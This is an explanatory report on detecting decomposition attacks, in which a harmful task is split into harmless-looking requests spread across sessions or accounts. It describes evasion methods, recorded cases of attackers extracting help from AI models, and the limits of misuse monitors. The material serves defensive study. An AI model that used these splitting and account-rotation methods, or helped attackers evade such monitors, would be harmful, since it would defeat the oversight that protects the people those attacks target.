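# Detecting harmful intent spread across many harmless-looking steps

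## How a harmful task is split, and why adding up evidence might catch it

A decomposition attack is a way to get an AI system to help with a task its developer has trained it to refuse. The attacker splits the task into smaller requests, each ordinary enough to get an answer, and then combines the answers. Most safeguards examine one request or one conversation at a time, so they may never examine the task as a whole. Several research groups have therefore proposed monitors that add up weak signs of harmful intent over many requests and raise an alarm once the total is high enough.

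Fraudulent job applications are a simple case. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) takes the example from a published threat report, which described people using language models at each step of recruitment to get remote jobs under false identities. A model that refuses to help someone pose as another person will still draft a cover letter and suggest answers to interview questions, which honest applicants also ask for all the time. The requests are harmful because the applicant is using a false identity, but that fact doesn't appear in any of them.

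### How a service screens its users

Services that offer AI models screen use in layers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trains Claude Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during the conversation and can block a reply. Finally, it reviews past use for patterns of misuse. When a biology request is blocked, the service sends it to Opus 5, a model less capable in biology, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

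A classifier typically produces a score, and the service picks a threshold above which it acts. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more honest people. Anthropic sets its cybersecurity classifiers to trigger even on some requests it knows are likely benign, and calls this a "safety margin".

Good classifiers take a lot of compute, so developers often put a smaller one in front. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a version in which a small classifier reads all traffic and passes roughly 10% of it to a larger one. Their final system flags only 0.05% of production traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar cascade with two thresholds, in which a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity) runs first and a language model that needs more compute can decide the cases between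 the thresholds. In such cascades, the second stage clears nearly everything that the first stage rated mildly suspicious. A monitor that judges each request alone makes no further use of those first-stage ratings, but a monitor with memory could keep them.

A monitor can store only information it has access to. A session is one continuous conversation, and an account is the registered identity under which a person opens sessions. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that unfold over several messages, distinguishes monitors that inspect a single turn from those that inspect a whole session and those that can link several sessions. A *stateless* monitor judges only the current request or conversation, while a *stateful* one also uses information kept from earlier ones. Services already carry some judgements about a user from one request to the next. For example,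 according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained its model GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests (those with both harmless and harmful applications) from users flagged as potentially high risk.

### Measuring a monitor

The *false-alarm rate* is the share of ordinary use that a monitor flags, and it needs a stated unit, such as requests or accounts. A monitor that flags one ordinary request in a thousand will flag nearly 10% of ordinary accounts at least once over a hundred requests, if its errors are independent. *Recall* is the share of campaigns the monitor catches, where a campaign is all the requests that serve one split harmful task, whichever sessions or accounts they come from. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are right. It depends on how common attackers are, so when attackers are rare, nearly all of a monitor's alarms can be false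 even if its recall is high and its false-alarm rate is low.

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance over all possible thresholds with a single number, the AUC or "area under the curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen campaign scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A high AUC can be misleading. Suppose a monitor gives its top score to every campaign and also to 10% of ordinary conversations. Its AUC is 0.95, yet no threshold brings the false-alarm rate below 10% without missing every campaign. Something similar happened in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), where twelve of fourteen monitor designs running on one model had an AUC above 0.90 on split tasks, but four of the fourteen had no usable threshold because they gave top scores to between 10%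 and 31% of the harmless records.

### What counts as a decomposition attack

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, define the tasks that a decomposition attack targets by three conditions. The service refuses a direct request for the task, the attacker's own model cannot complete it unaided, and that model can split it into two or more requests, each of which a stateless monitor ought to allow. The answers together are enough to complete the task, but no single answer is.

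The core of this fits in two lines. Let K stand for what the attacker can already do, and let G(K, S) equal 1 if the answers to a set of requests S, added to K, achieve the harmful goal, and 0 if they do not. A set R of two or more requests is a decomposition attack when

G(K, R) = 1, and G(K, {r}) = 0 for every single request r in R,

and the attacker goes on to combine the answers. K matters because the same answer may be the last missing piece for an expert and useless to a novice. Sessions do not come into it. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) treats the variant in which the attacker asks each question in an independent session and recombines the answers outside the model, but a task split within one long conversation qualifies too. Nor do the two lines guarantee that each request looks innocent. A clumsy attacker may send a piece that any classifier would stop, and it is the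 further condition of Sun and colleagues, that each request ought to pass on its own, that picks out the hard version of the problem.

A *jailbreak* is a technique that bypasses a model's safeguards, so that the model gives an answer it should have refused. A good enough filter on the model's output could find that forbidden answer, but a decomposition attack may leave no such answer to find. Some jailbreaks resemble decomposition attacks. Cunningham and colleagues describe "reconstruction attacks", in which the attacker scatters the fragments of a forbidden question through one long input and has the model reassemble them. These are jailbreaks because the model then answers the forbidden question itself. Cunningham and colleagues found that such attacks often became detectable once the model started to respond.

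Gradual escalation is a jailbreak spread over several messages. The user begins with harmless talk and gradually moves to a request the model would have refused at the start. Li and colleagues classify both escalation and session-splitting as "multi-turn jailbreaks", and one attack can use both, so the labels in the literature don't reliably distinguish them. The two methods differ in whether the attacker needs the model to give a forbidden answer at any point.

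Some people ask for sensitive-sounding things out of curiosity or for their work. A *matched benign request* is an ordinary user's request for the same piece of help that a campaign needs. Sun and colleagues collected 11,393 of these, covering the 365 pieces that make up their 91 test tasks. They rotated which request supplied the attacker's answer and which ones stood for unrelated normal use, so the two kinds of user differed in where the answer went, and learning particular wording would not help a monitor tell them apart.

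A student might ask for every piece of some harmful task over the course of a term, read the answers and never combine them. By the definition above this is not an attack, so an alarm would be a false one, even though the service's log might match an attacker's line for line. Sun and colleagues score attacks in two ways. An attack succeeds "abstractly" once one party has received every piece, and it is "realized" only if the pieces also assemble into a result that passes a test. The student's log meets the abstract standard. A service could reasonably decide that holding all the pieces is dangerous enough to act on, but it would then be restricting access to a capability, whatever the user's intent, and would have to count blocking such students as a drawback. The benchmark doesn't measure that drawback, because no honest user in it ever collects a complete set.

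Harmful intent can also form partway through a series of requests. Suppose someone asks for three of five pieces in the course of honest work, then sees what they could add up to and asks for the other two with the harmful goal in mind. The three earlier answers belong to K, what the attacker already had, and the campaign starts with the fourth request. (If only one piece had been missing, a single request would have completed the task, so strictly speaking it would not have been split.) The first three requests count fully towards the capability but give a monitor no evidence of harmful intent, since there was none. Averaging over the whole account would therefore dilute the later evidence with the earlier innocent requests.

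### Where the idea comes from

Two papers of 2024 turned the worry into experiments. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, argued that robustness against jailbreaks could not be enough, because an adversary may only want to infer something from answers that are each permissible. They automated the process. One language model broke a forbidden multiple-choice question into subquestions, put these to a second model behind a safety filter, and used the replies to choose an answer. Their measure of harm, *impermissible information leakage*, is

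p_after × log(p_after / p_before),

where the two probabilities are those that the attacking model gives to the correct answer before and after the exchange. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 scores about 2 in natural logarithms. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is the same ninefold increase but scores only 0.02, since the attacker still does not know the answer.

With the small model Mistral-7B as the attacker, splitting leaked 0.95 on biology questions, against 0.43 for an established jailbreak method called PAIR. Splitting also leaked more in the three other comparisons, though one of the four gaps was not statistically significant. The filter's low flag rate matters more for detection. An attack typically took six exchanges. On biology questions, it drew 0.34 flags on average with the Mistral attacker, or roughly one in 18 exchanges, and 0.03 with a Llama attacker, or roughly one in 200.

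Glukhov and colleagues also proved a bound on how leakage accumulates. If a safeguard limits each exchange to leaking at most ε, then k independent exchanges can leak up to kε, plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. A service that wants a low total must therefore let each answer leak very little. They also showed that any safeguard with such a guarantee limits what honest users can learn.

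In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the attacker two models, a strong one that refuses harmful work and a weak one that does not. They observed that many harmful tasks combine a part that is hard but benign with a part that is easy but harmful, so the attacker can send each part to the model that will do it. They tested this on 100 programming problems, each paired with three different security flaws, for a total of 300 test cases. The attacker had to produce working code that deliberately contained the flaw, and GPT-4 judged the results. From a single prompt, Claude 3 Opus alone never succeeded and Llama 2 70B alone succeeded 2% of the time. Combining the two raised the success rate to 43%. The relative gain was smaller when the weak model already succeeded fairly often alone. Mistral 7B went from 24% alone to 50% with Opus.

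In another variant, the weak model generated harmless tasks related to the harmful one, the strong model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions as worked examples. The strong model received no part of the harmful task, so a monitor on its side has even less to find. Jones and colleagues concluded that the risk would persist even for a model that nobody could jailbreak. In September 2026, Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues found in *Divide, Consult, Conquer* that splitting still transfers abilities from newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, to a weaker model that the attacker controls.

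### The argument for accumulation

In an invented example, a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which are running campaigns. A lightweight classifier flags 2% of ordinary requests and 10% of campaign requests. The 10% is higher than the flag rates that Glukhov and colleagues measured.

If every account sends one request, the classifier flags about 20,000 ordinary requests and 10 that belong to campaigns. Its precision is 0.05%, which is too low to act on. Suppose instead that every account sends twenty requests, all of the attackers' requests serve their campaigns, and the service acts only on accounts with three or more flags. If the flags fall independently, this rule catches about 32% of the campaigns and 0.7% of the ordinary accounts. A campaign is therefore about 46 times as likely as an ordinary account to get three or more flags in twenty requests, while a single campaign request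 is only five times as likely to be flagged as an ordinary one.

The case for stateful monitoring generalises from this arithmetic. It has five premises:

1. A campaign's requests, singly or together, are likelier from an attacker than from an ordinary user.
2. The service can tell which requests belong together.
3. Enough evidence arrives before the harm is done.
4. The false alarms are affordable.
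5. The attacker cannot cheaply remove the evidence.

Therefore accumulation catches split misuse.

The invented service example assumes premise 1, since its classifier flags campaign requests five times as often as benign ones. That difference might disappear when campaign requests are compared with matched benign requests, and then adding up evidence from single requests would reveal nothing, however many there were. Premise 1 would then depend on the words "or together", because a combination of pieces may be rare among honest users even when each piece is common.

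Researchers differ on premise 2. Brown and colleagues assume the defender can follow a user under a stable account, keep a buffer of past queries and answers, and block the user when the accumulated evidence points to misuse. Sun and colleagues assume the attacker can spread the requests over identities that the service cannot link.

Premises 3 and 4 are in tension. Under the three-flag rule, the service still has to review about 7,000 innocent accounts to find 32 guilty ones, which is a reason to raise the threshold. But at a flag rate of 10%, it takes an average of 30 requests to collect three flags. A campaign of six requests, the typical length in the 2024 experiments, would reach three flags less than 2% of the time.

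As for premise 5, an attacker who suspects a monitor can reword requests, pad them with unrelated ones or open fresh accounts, and each of these works against one of the other four premises. All four could hold on the traffic a service sees today but fail once attackers learn how the monitor works.

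## Task splitting in recorded misuse

Attackers split tasks in practice as well as in experiments. Most public accounts come from AI companies describing users they have banned, and a few come from security researchers and the police. For each case, it is useful to ask what the attacker split, what they split it across, what exposed them, and whether that happened before any harm.

### A state espionage campaign

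The best-documented case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 the company detected attacks on roughly 30 organisations by a group it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. A handful of the attacks succeeded. The group had built a program that divided each intrusion into technical jobs and gave them to separate instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", while the program kept track of the attack and combined results from many sessions.

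Besides splitting up the task, the group's operators posed as employees of security firms and got Claude to help by presenting the work as defensive testing. The campaign therefore combined decomposition with something closer to a jailbreak. Honest security testers routinely make the same claim, so it does little to help detect misuse unless the service can check who is making it.

Anthropic credits the detection to "the sustained nature of the attack". At its peak the group sent several requests per second, far more than a person could type. This suggests that accumulating evidence over many steps helped, but Anthropic doesn't describe what its systems added up, or whether they had combined evidence from different sessions before the first alarm. Investigators did combine it afterwards, during ten days of mapping the operation and banning accounts as they found them. Speed is also an ambiguous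 sign, because honest developers run automated agents too. The alarm came after some of the intrusions had succeeded, and Anthropic wrote that it was prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### Logs from attackers' own machines

AI coding tools store a history of prompts on the user's computer. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-research group, published an analysis of many such histories from attackers' machines. The attackers had accidentally exposed the histories online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). These logs are valuable because they can include attackers whose misuse no AI company noticed.

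Cisco Talos found that splitting work across sessions and files was an effective way to get past the models' safeguards. But many attackers got the models to comply just by claiming that they owned the target or were taking part in a hacking competition. As long as such claims work, few attackers have a reason to split their tasks carefully, so the logs may understate how much splitting a stricter service would face.

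The most thorough task splitting was in Hephaestus, an attack toolkit that ran campaigns over several months without supervision. Its operators worded instructions neutrally and divided the work among more than a dozen agents with separate roles, none of which was given the full objective. The campaigns compromised a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia. Talos found little or no sign that a model had objected. Logs on an attacker's machine would not show whether the AI company's monitoring had flagged the activity, but any such flag did not prevent those compromises.

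Another attacker, with little programming skill, asked a model for tools to flood websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. Evidence of the real purpose accumulated within a single conversation. The model started to object once that purpose was plain, and its objections grew stronger as the attacker went on, but by then it had already supplied the basic tools.

Even a complete history may not reveal the user's intent. Talos read 64 sessions by a Portuguese-speaking security tester, in which the model ran more than 500 commands. Some details suggested a legitimate consulting job, while others counted against it. Talos says it is generally hard to tell whether such people are working for a client or have invented one to get the model's help. More requests of the same kind would not settle this, because it depends on whether the target's owner had agreed to the test.

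### Linking sessions and accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an attacker in Iran used free accounts under 16 organisations to build spying software and fake login pages aimed at other Iranians. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the attacker broke the projects into ordinary web-development requests and spread them over later, smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests, so it is unknown how much splitting them helped the attacker.

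This attacker also made openly malicious requests, which were refused, whereas the argument for accumulation describes a campaign of requests that each look nearly innocent. If a monitor had kept a record of the refusals and could connect the accounts, they would have been good grounds for treating the web-development work that followed as suspicious. A more disciplined attacker would never make the direct request, so there would be no refusals to record. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a Russian-speaking malware developer, whose direct requests ChatGPT refused, used several accounts to collect pieces of code that were not malicious in themselves and then probably assembled them elsewhere.

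According to Anthropic, a weapons group in northern Yemen used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid the software's purpose and, instead of relying on many accounts, divided the work across sessions so that no session revealed the full aim. Safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic discovered the group through an internal investigation into suspected weapons work and banned its accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

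Spreading work over several accounts leaves less evidence in each. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake political news, using a program that always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. The totals that Anthropic reports, at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, come to about 100 such batches, or three to four per account. Each batch was usable propaganda on its own, so this was not a decomposition attack. But rotating accounts in the same way during a decomposition attack would leave an account-level monitor with only a few requests to combine. The fixed format of the batches could, however, help a service link the accounts. Anthropic has since built detectors based on the operation's patterns, in case its operator returns.

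A single account can also contain requests from several people. One account that Anthropic investigated was a reseller's relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, a French-speaking activist hacked political organisations for a month using stolen API keys, the credentials a customer's software uses to call the model. The hacker's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' rightful owners. A running total for such an account would combine evidence of one person's misuse with other people's ordinary work.

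Investigators often link accounts using information that doesn't appear in any request. OpenAI describes a group of Korean-language accounts that each handled one technical job, many of them active during the same narrow windows of time. It connected the Russian-speaking developer to criminal groups through posts on Telegram. In a third operation, a ChatGPT account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how the company tied one group of accounts to a wider propaganda network, partly by observing which X profiles reposted the group's material.

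A single company may not see every step of a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different points in their work. Companies can partly make up for this by sharing what they find. For example, Anthropic uncovered a Kenyan influence operation after a tip from OpenAI.

Sometimes a long history helps because it contains one revealing document. A Russian procurement manager used Claude to request price quotes, draft tender documents and look up suppliers. Anthropic calls these requests "individually mundane" and says they make such activity particularly hard to identify. But the manager also had Claude write briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. One such briefing is stronger evidence than many price enquiries. A monitor that reads everything has more chances to find such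 a briefing, which is a separate benefit from combining weak signs. An attacker could prevent this by writing the briefings without Claude.

### The Las Vegas bombing

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas and fatally shot himself. The day before he rented the truck, he had asked ChatGPT a series of questions about obtaining and using explosives, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025). Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025) reported that police disclosed the ChatGPT questions nearly a week after the explosion.

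Some accounts of the questions sound more alarming than others. GigaLaw's *Man in Cybertruck Explosion Used ChatGPT to Plan Attack, Police Say* mentions explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A sport shooter might ask about all of these. The sheriff's list in CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say* is harder to explain innocently because it includes how much explosive the bomber would need and how to buy a phone without identifying himself.

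This was probably not a decomposition attack, since none of these reports suggests that Livelsberger divided up his questions to avoid a refusal. OpenAI told Scripps News that ChatGPT had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. If so, the answers added little to what he could have found himself. But detecting his intent posed the same problem as detecting a split task, because most of the questions looked less dangerous than the purpose connecting them.

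A monitor could have collected only one short series of questions. The question about fireworks is very weak evidence on its own, but the combination of explosives, ammunition and an untraceable phone is much rarer. Suppose he asked six questions and a classifier flags half of the questions from someone planning a bombing and 2% of ordinary ones. (These numbers are invented, and the 50% is generous.) A rule that required three flags would catch such a person about 66% of the time. It would also flag about 0.015% of ordinary accounts, or 150 in a million, if the flags were independent. The real number would be higher, because a sport shooter or someone planning a fireworks display is likely to ask several such questions in a row.

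An alarm that day would have come before he rented the truck, while there was still time to act. But refusing to answer him would have achieved little if the information was easy to find elsewhere. Reporting him to the police might have achieved more, but the service would have needed a way to tell him apart from the 150 or more innocent people the same rule had flagged.

### What the record leaves out

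AI companies can publish only the cases they catch, and they choose among those. Anthropic warns that the operations in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel. Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but this larger collection also excludes campaigns that nobody noticed. The published cases therefore can't be used to calculate recall, which requires the number of missed campaigns. They probably also over-represent long, busy and careless campaigns, which leave the most evidence. A short campaign like Livelsberger's may become known only because the harm was public.

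The Talos logs come from hackers careless enough to expose their own files, so they can include hackers whom no AI company had caught. Checking how many of the hackers in the logs the companies had already banned would give a rough estimate of recall for similarly careless attackers.

Figures on false alarms are even scarcer. The closest in Anthropic's September report come from a search through 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states. The search found about 35 research projects, and most were ordinary civilian science, even though the company had reason to suspect this group. These figures don't give a false-alarm rate, because Anthropic selected the activity by institution and doesn't say how many accounts it searched.

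A ban does not prove harmful intent either. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its five biology cases meant any harm. It banned two of them, who were working on toxins, for using Claude from countries where it does not offer the service. A monitor trained to predict such bans might end up detecting people who hide their location, whether or not they were splitting a harmful task.

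## How much evidence a harmless-looking step carries

The first premise of the argument for accumulating evidence is that a campaign's requests, individually or together, are more likely to come from an attacker than from an ordinary user. How much more likely determines how many requests a monitor needs before an alarm is justified.

### Measuring evidence in nats

The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is its probability in a campaign divided by its probability in ordinary use. In the invented service, the classifier flags 10% of campaign requests and 2% of ordinary ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 5. The classifier leaves 90% of campaign requests and 98% of ordinary ones unflagged, so the absence of a flag has a ratio of 0.92, which is slight evidence of ordinary use.

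The ratios of independent observations multiply, so it is easier to add their logarithms. Natural logarithms give the evidence in *nats*. A flag adds ln 5 = 1.609 nats and a request without a flag subtracts 0.085, so about 19 unflagged requests cancel one flag.

In *Weight of Evidence*, the statistician I. J. Good describes how Alan Turing used this method to break German ciphers in the Second World War. Turing's unit was the deciban, about 0.23 nats, which Good considered roughly the smallest amount of evidence a person can perceive. Turing also found that the likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis averages exactly 1. For an ordinary request in the example, the average is 0.02 × 5 + 0.98 × 0.918 = 1. If the ratios a service assigns to ordinary traffic average well above 1, it is overstating its evidence.

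Evidence, measured in nats, adds to the log-odds that an account is running a campaign. If 100 of 1,000,000 accounts are running campaigns, each account starts with log-odds of about −9.2, so a monitor needs about 9.2 nats of evidence against an account before the account is as likely as not to be running one.

The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* is the average evidence per observation when the observations do come from a campaign:

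D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the probability of observation x in a campaign and Q(x) is its probability in ordinary use. For the flags, this is 0.10 × 1.609 − 0.90 × 0.085, or 0.084 nats. That is little more than a third of a deciban. At this rate, a campaign needs about 110 steps to produce 9.2 nats on average.

### A ceiling on recall

Seven campaign steps yield 0.59 nats on average, and this figure limits every possible way of processing the flags. The reason is the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem stating that no calculation on data can increase the divergence between the two sources that might have produced it. An alarm is a calculation with two possible results, yes and no. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, used the inequality to limit how well a prison warden can tell whether innocent-looking messages contain a secret, which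 is the same statistical problem. If r is the recall, f is the share of ordinary accounts that the monitor flags, and n is the number of independent steps, then

r ln(r / f) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r) / (1 − f)) ≤ nD.

Suppose the service is willing to flag one ordinary account in 10,000, or about 100 in total. With seven steps, the right-hand side is 0.59 and the largest recall that satisfies the inequality is about 10%, so no rule using these flags could catch more than about 10 of the 100 campaigns.

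Counting flags does much worse. A rule that acts on accounts with three or more flags in seven requests catches 2.6% of campaigns, but it also acts on 0.026% of ordinary accounts, which is more than the service allows. A threshold of four flags satisfies the limit easily but catches only 0.27% of campaigns. The best possible rule for these flags within the limit would act on every account with four or more and on a random 37% of those with exactly three, and would catch 1.1% of campaigns.

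The ceiling is higher than this because it depends only on the average evidence, and other signals with the same average are easier to use. For example, a single sign that appeared in 10% of campaigns and 0.01% of ordinary accounts would also provide about 0.59 nats of evidence on average, and a monitor that looked for it would reach the ceiling.

An average also doesn't show how often the evidence misleads. Turing showed that when a sum of evidence follows a normal distribution, its variance in nats is twice its mean. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, calls this "perhaps the most terrifying theorem in mathematics". By this rule, a sum that averages 0.59 nats would fall below zero about 29% of the time. The flags in the example mislead more often, because about 48% of seven-step campaigns draw no flag, and the monitor's estimate that they are harmful ends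 slightly lower than it started.

An attacker may be able to lower the ceiling by splitting the task into smaller pieces. Brown and colleagues found that as the number of pieces grew, the pieces looked more benign and the attack became more accurate. A longer campaign gives a monitor more chances to flag something, but this may not make up for the weaker evidence in each step. When the two flag rates are close, the divergence is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between them. In the following table, the flag rate for ordinary requests stays at 2% and the limit on false alarms stays at one ordinary account in 10,000.

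| Flag rate for campaign steps | Average evidence per step | Fewest steps at which the ceiling allows 50% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.084 nats | 47 |
| 6% | 0.027 nats | 147 |
| 4% | 0.0079 nats | 494 |
| 3% | 0.0022 nats | 1,767 |

Each time the gap between the flag rates halves, it takes more than three times as many steps to produce the same amount of evidence. If an attacker doubles the number of steps from 7 to 14 and this halves the gap, the total evidence falls from 0.59 to 0.37 nats.

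The ceiling applies to whatever the monitor measures. A service that keeps the classifier's full score instead of a yes-or-no flag, or reads the text of the request, has at least as much evidence and may have more. The gain depends on which ordinary requests it must distinguish from the campaign's. Brown and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.60 for a standard classifier on single steps and 0.76 after tuning, but the harmless steps in that test came from different questions.

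Each step provides much weaker evidence when attack steps are compared with matched benign requests, which ask for the same help. Sun and colleagues tested each of their monitors at many thresholds on kinds of task it had not been trained on. At the median setting, a monitor blocked attack steps only 1.028 times as often as matched benign requests. If it blocks 1% of the matched requests, each step provides about four millionths of a nat of evidence, so a campaign would need roughly 150,000 steps to accumulate 0.59 nats.

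The ratio is near 1 partly because Sun and colleagues designed the benchmark to rotate the attacker's role among requests for the same piece. Their result applies when honest users want exactly the same help as attackers and word their requests in the same ways. How often that is true on a real service is unknown.

In Sun and colleagues' data, all the matched benign requests began with the same 162 characters, left over from the way the dataset was built, and the original attack requests did not. Five of the eight scoring methods separated the two groups with an AUC above 0.97. When Sun and colleagues deleted the shared opening, the AUCs of those five methods fell to between 0.49 and 0.53, close to guessing. A service that estimates likelihood ratios from artificial attacks could easily mistake a similar artifact for evidence of harmful intent.

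A request can look harmless without being ordinary. Cachin gives the example of a perfectly encrypted message, which would be undetectable among random bits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. Similarly, a harmless-looking request is still evidence if attackers make it much more often than other users do. But the closer each step comes to what ordinary users ask, the less evidence the steps provide together.

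### Evidence in the combination

A set of requests can be rare even when each request in it is common. Suppose a harmful task needs three pieces of help, and 1% of ordinary accounts ask for each piece, independently of the others. Then one ordinary account in a million asks for all three, while every completed campaign does. The full set therefore has a likelihood ratio of a million, or 13.8 nats, which is more than enough to overcome the initial log-odds of −9.2.

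The ratio of one million assumes that an ordinary user's requests for the three pieces are independent of one another. Suppose instead that one profession often needs all three, so that one ordinary account in 10,000 asks for them all. The ratio then falls to 10,000, or 9.2 nats. If all 100 campaigns on the service pursued this task, the monitor would find them alongside about 100 honest accounts instead of one.

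A monitor that scores each request by how harmful it sounds misses this evidence, because all three requests sound ordinary. It could do better by recording which pieces each account has asked for. If the service had only this one task to worry about, simple addition would even work in the independent case. Each piece would have a ratio of 100, since every campaign asks for it and 1% of ordinary accounts do, and three times 4.6 nats makes 13.8. But the same sum would overstate the evidence a hundredfold once the profession came into it. Good gives a rule that holds whether or not the observations are independent:

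W(E₁ and E₂) = W(E₁) + W(E₂ given E₁),

where W is the evidence in favour of a campaign. The second term compares only campaigns and ordinary accounts that have already produced the first observation. In the example with the profession, the first piece still contributes 4.6 nats. People who have asked for it are now much likelier to ask for the other two as well, so those add only 4.6 nats between them instead of 9.2.

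The rule also prevents double counting. If a user rephrases one flagged question nine times, a monitor that treats the ten flags as independent will count 16 nats of evidence. Most of that should not count, because a classifier that flags a question is likely to flag close paraphrases of it, whoever is asking.

Adding up separate scores for each piece can fail completely when the service must guard against many tasks. Suppose there are 100 harmful tasks, each with three pieces of its own, and campaigns divide evenly among them. Only 1% of campaigns ask for any given piece, the same share as among ordinary accounts. Every piece therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the scores add up to zero. But every campaign asks for all three pieces of one task, which only about one ordinary account in 10,000 does by chance.

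If ordinary users' requests are independent of one another, the average evidence in a whole history is the sum of the divergences of the separate requests plus the *total correlation* of the campaign's requests, which measures how strongly they depend on one another. Scoring each request separately can capture only the sum. In the example with 100 tasks, the sum is zero, so all the evidence is in the total correlation.

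A *joint model* can use this second part because it estimates how probable the whole history is under each explanation. It can still score requests one at a time and keep a running total, as long as each score takes the earlier requests into account. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends this approach for monitoring deployed models generally. Xie treats prompts, answers and feedback as one dependent process and lets each score depend on the history as well as the latest exchange.

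*BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system for screening the work of AI agents that design genomes. Its developers tested it on three types of attack, with 60 attack sessions and 60 matched harmless sessions for each. For two of the types, a screen that examined each call separately missed every attack session, while a check on the session as a whole caught all 120 and raised no false alarms on the 120 harmless sessions. The third type provides little evidence about what checking the whole session adds, because the call-by-call screen had already flagged every call.

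These sessions were artificial, and 120 are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even with no false alarms in 120 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, and an alarm would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 40. A large service would need much stronger evidence.

The relations between requests can be evidence of harmful intent even if the monitor has no list of harmful combinations. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) presents AdvGuard, a defence against attempts to extract a developer's hidden instructions to a model. AdvGuard links similar queries into clusters and scores each cluster by its size and the strength of its links. Ordinary queries mostly stay isolated or form small, loose clusters, whereas someone who keeps rewording an extraction attempt creates a large, dense one. Because typical scores vary with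 the volume and kind of traffic, AdvGuard looks for outliers instead of applying a fixed threshold.

Similarity works here because the attacker keeps asking for the same thing. The pieces of a split task may have little in common, so a monitor has to judge whether they fit together, which is harder. Sun and colleagues gave a language model 120 small sets of requests and asked whether each set was enough to complete a harmful task. The model's AUC was 0.758. At the threshold where it caught every complete set, it also accepted 48.3% of the incomplete ones. A "yes" at that threshold adds 0.73 nats of evidence that the set is complete, less than half as much as a single flag adds in the invented service.

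### Capability and intent

A complete set of pieces is evidence of the capability someone is seeking. It is evidence of harmful intent only to the extent that few honest people want the same capability. Experiments by Sun and colleagues show this difference. Five of their eight scoring methods distinguished requests for pieces of harmful tasks from unrelated traffic well, with AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99. But once the shared opening was removed, the same five methods did little better than chance at distinguishing the attacker's requests from matched benign ones.

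Reworr argues in *Decomposition as a Long-Term LLM Safety Flaw*, an unfinished draft from Palisade Research, that a criminal hacker and a hired security tester need mostly the same subtasks and differ mainly in what they do afterwards. A separate request for one subtask is also compatible with more possible goals than a request for the full task.

A monitor can't observe intent, but it can infer it from things it can observe, as courts do. An observation counts as evidence if it is more likely under one intent than under the other. Good lists motive, opportunity and ability as roughly independent kinds of evidence in a criminal trial. On an AI service, requests for the pieces of a task bear mainly on ability. Evidence of motive might be a stated purpose, or an earlier attempt to get the harmful task done directly.

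In the earlier example, 100 attackers and 100 honest professionals have all asked for the same three pieces, so the odds that any one of these accounts is running a campaign are even. If 30% of the attackers but only 1% of the professionals had previously made an openly harmful request that the model refused, such a request would have a likelihood ratio of 30 within this group. The odds for an account that made one would rise to 30 to 1. A monitor that acted on such requests would catch 30 of the attackers and about one professional.

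A monitor has to compare the attackers with professionals who need all three pieces for their work, because almost no one else requests all three. Expert vocabulary, for example, may be rare among users overall, so a monitor that compared the attackers with all users might treat it as suspicious. But it is normal among these professionals and may even count in a user's favour.

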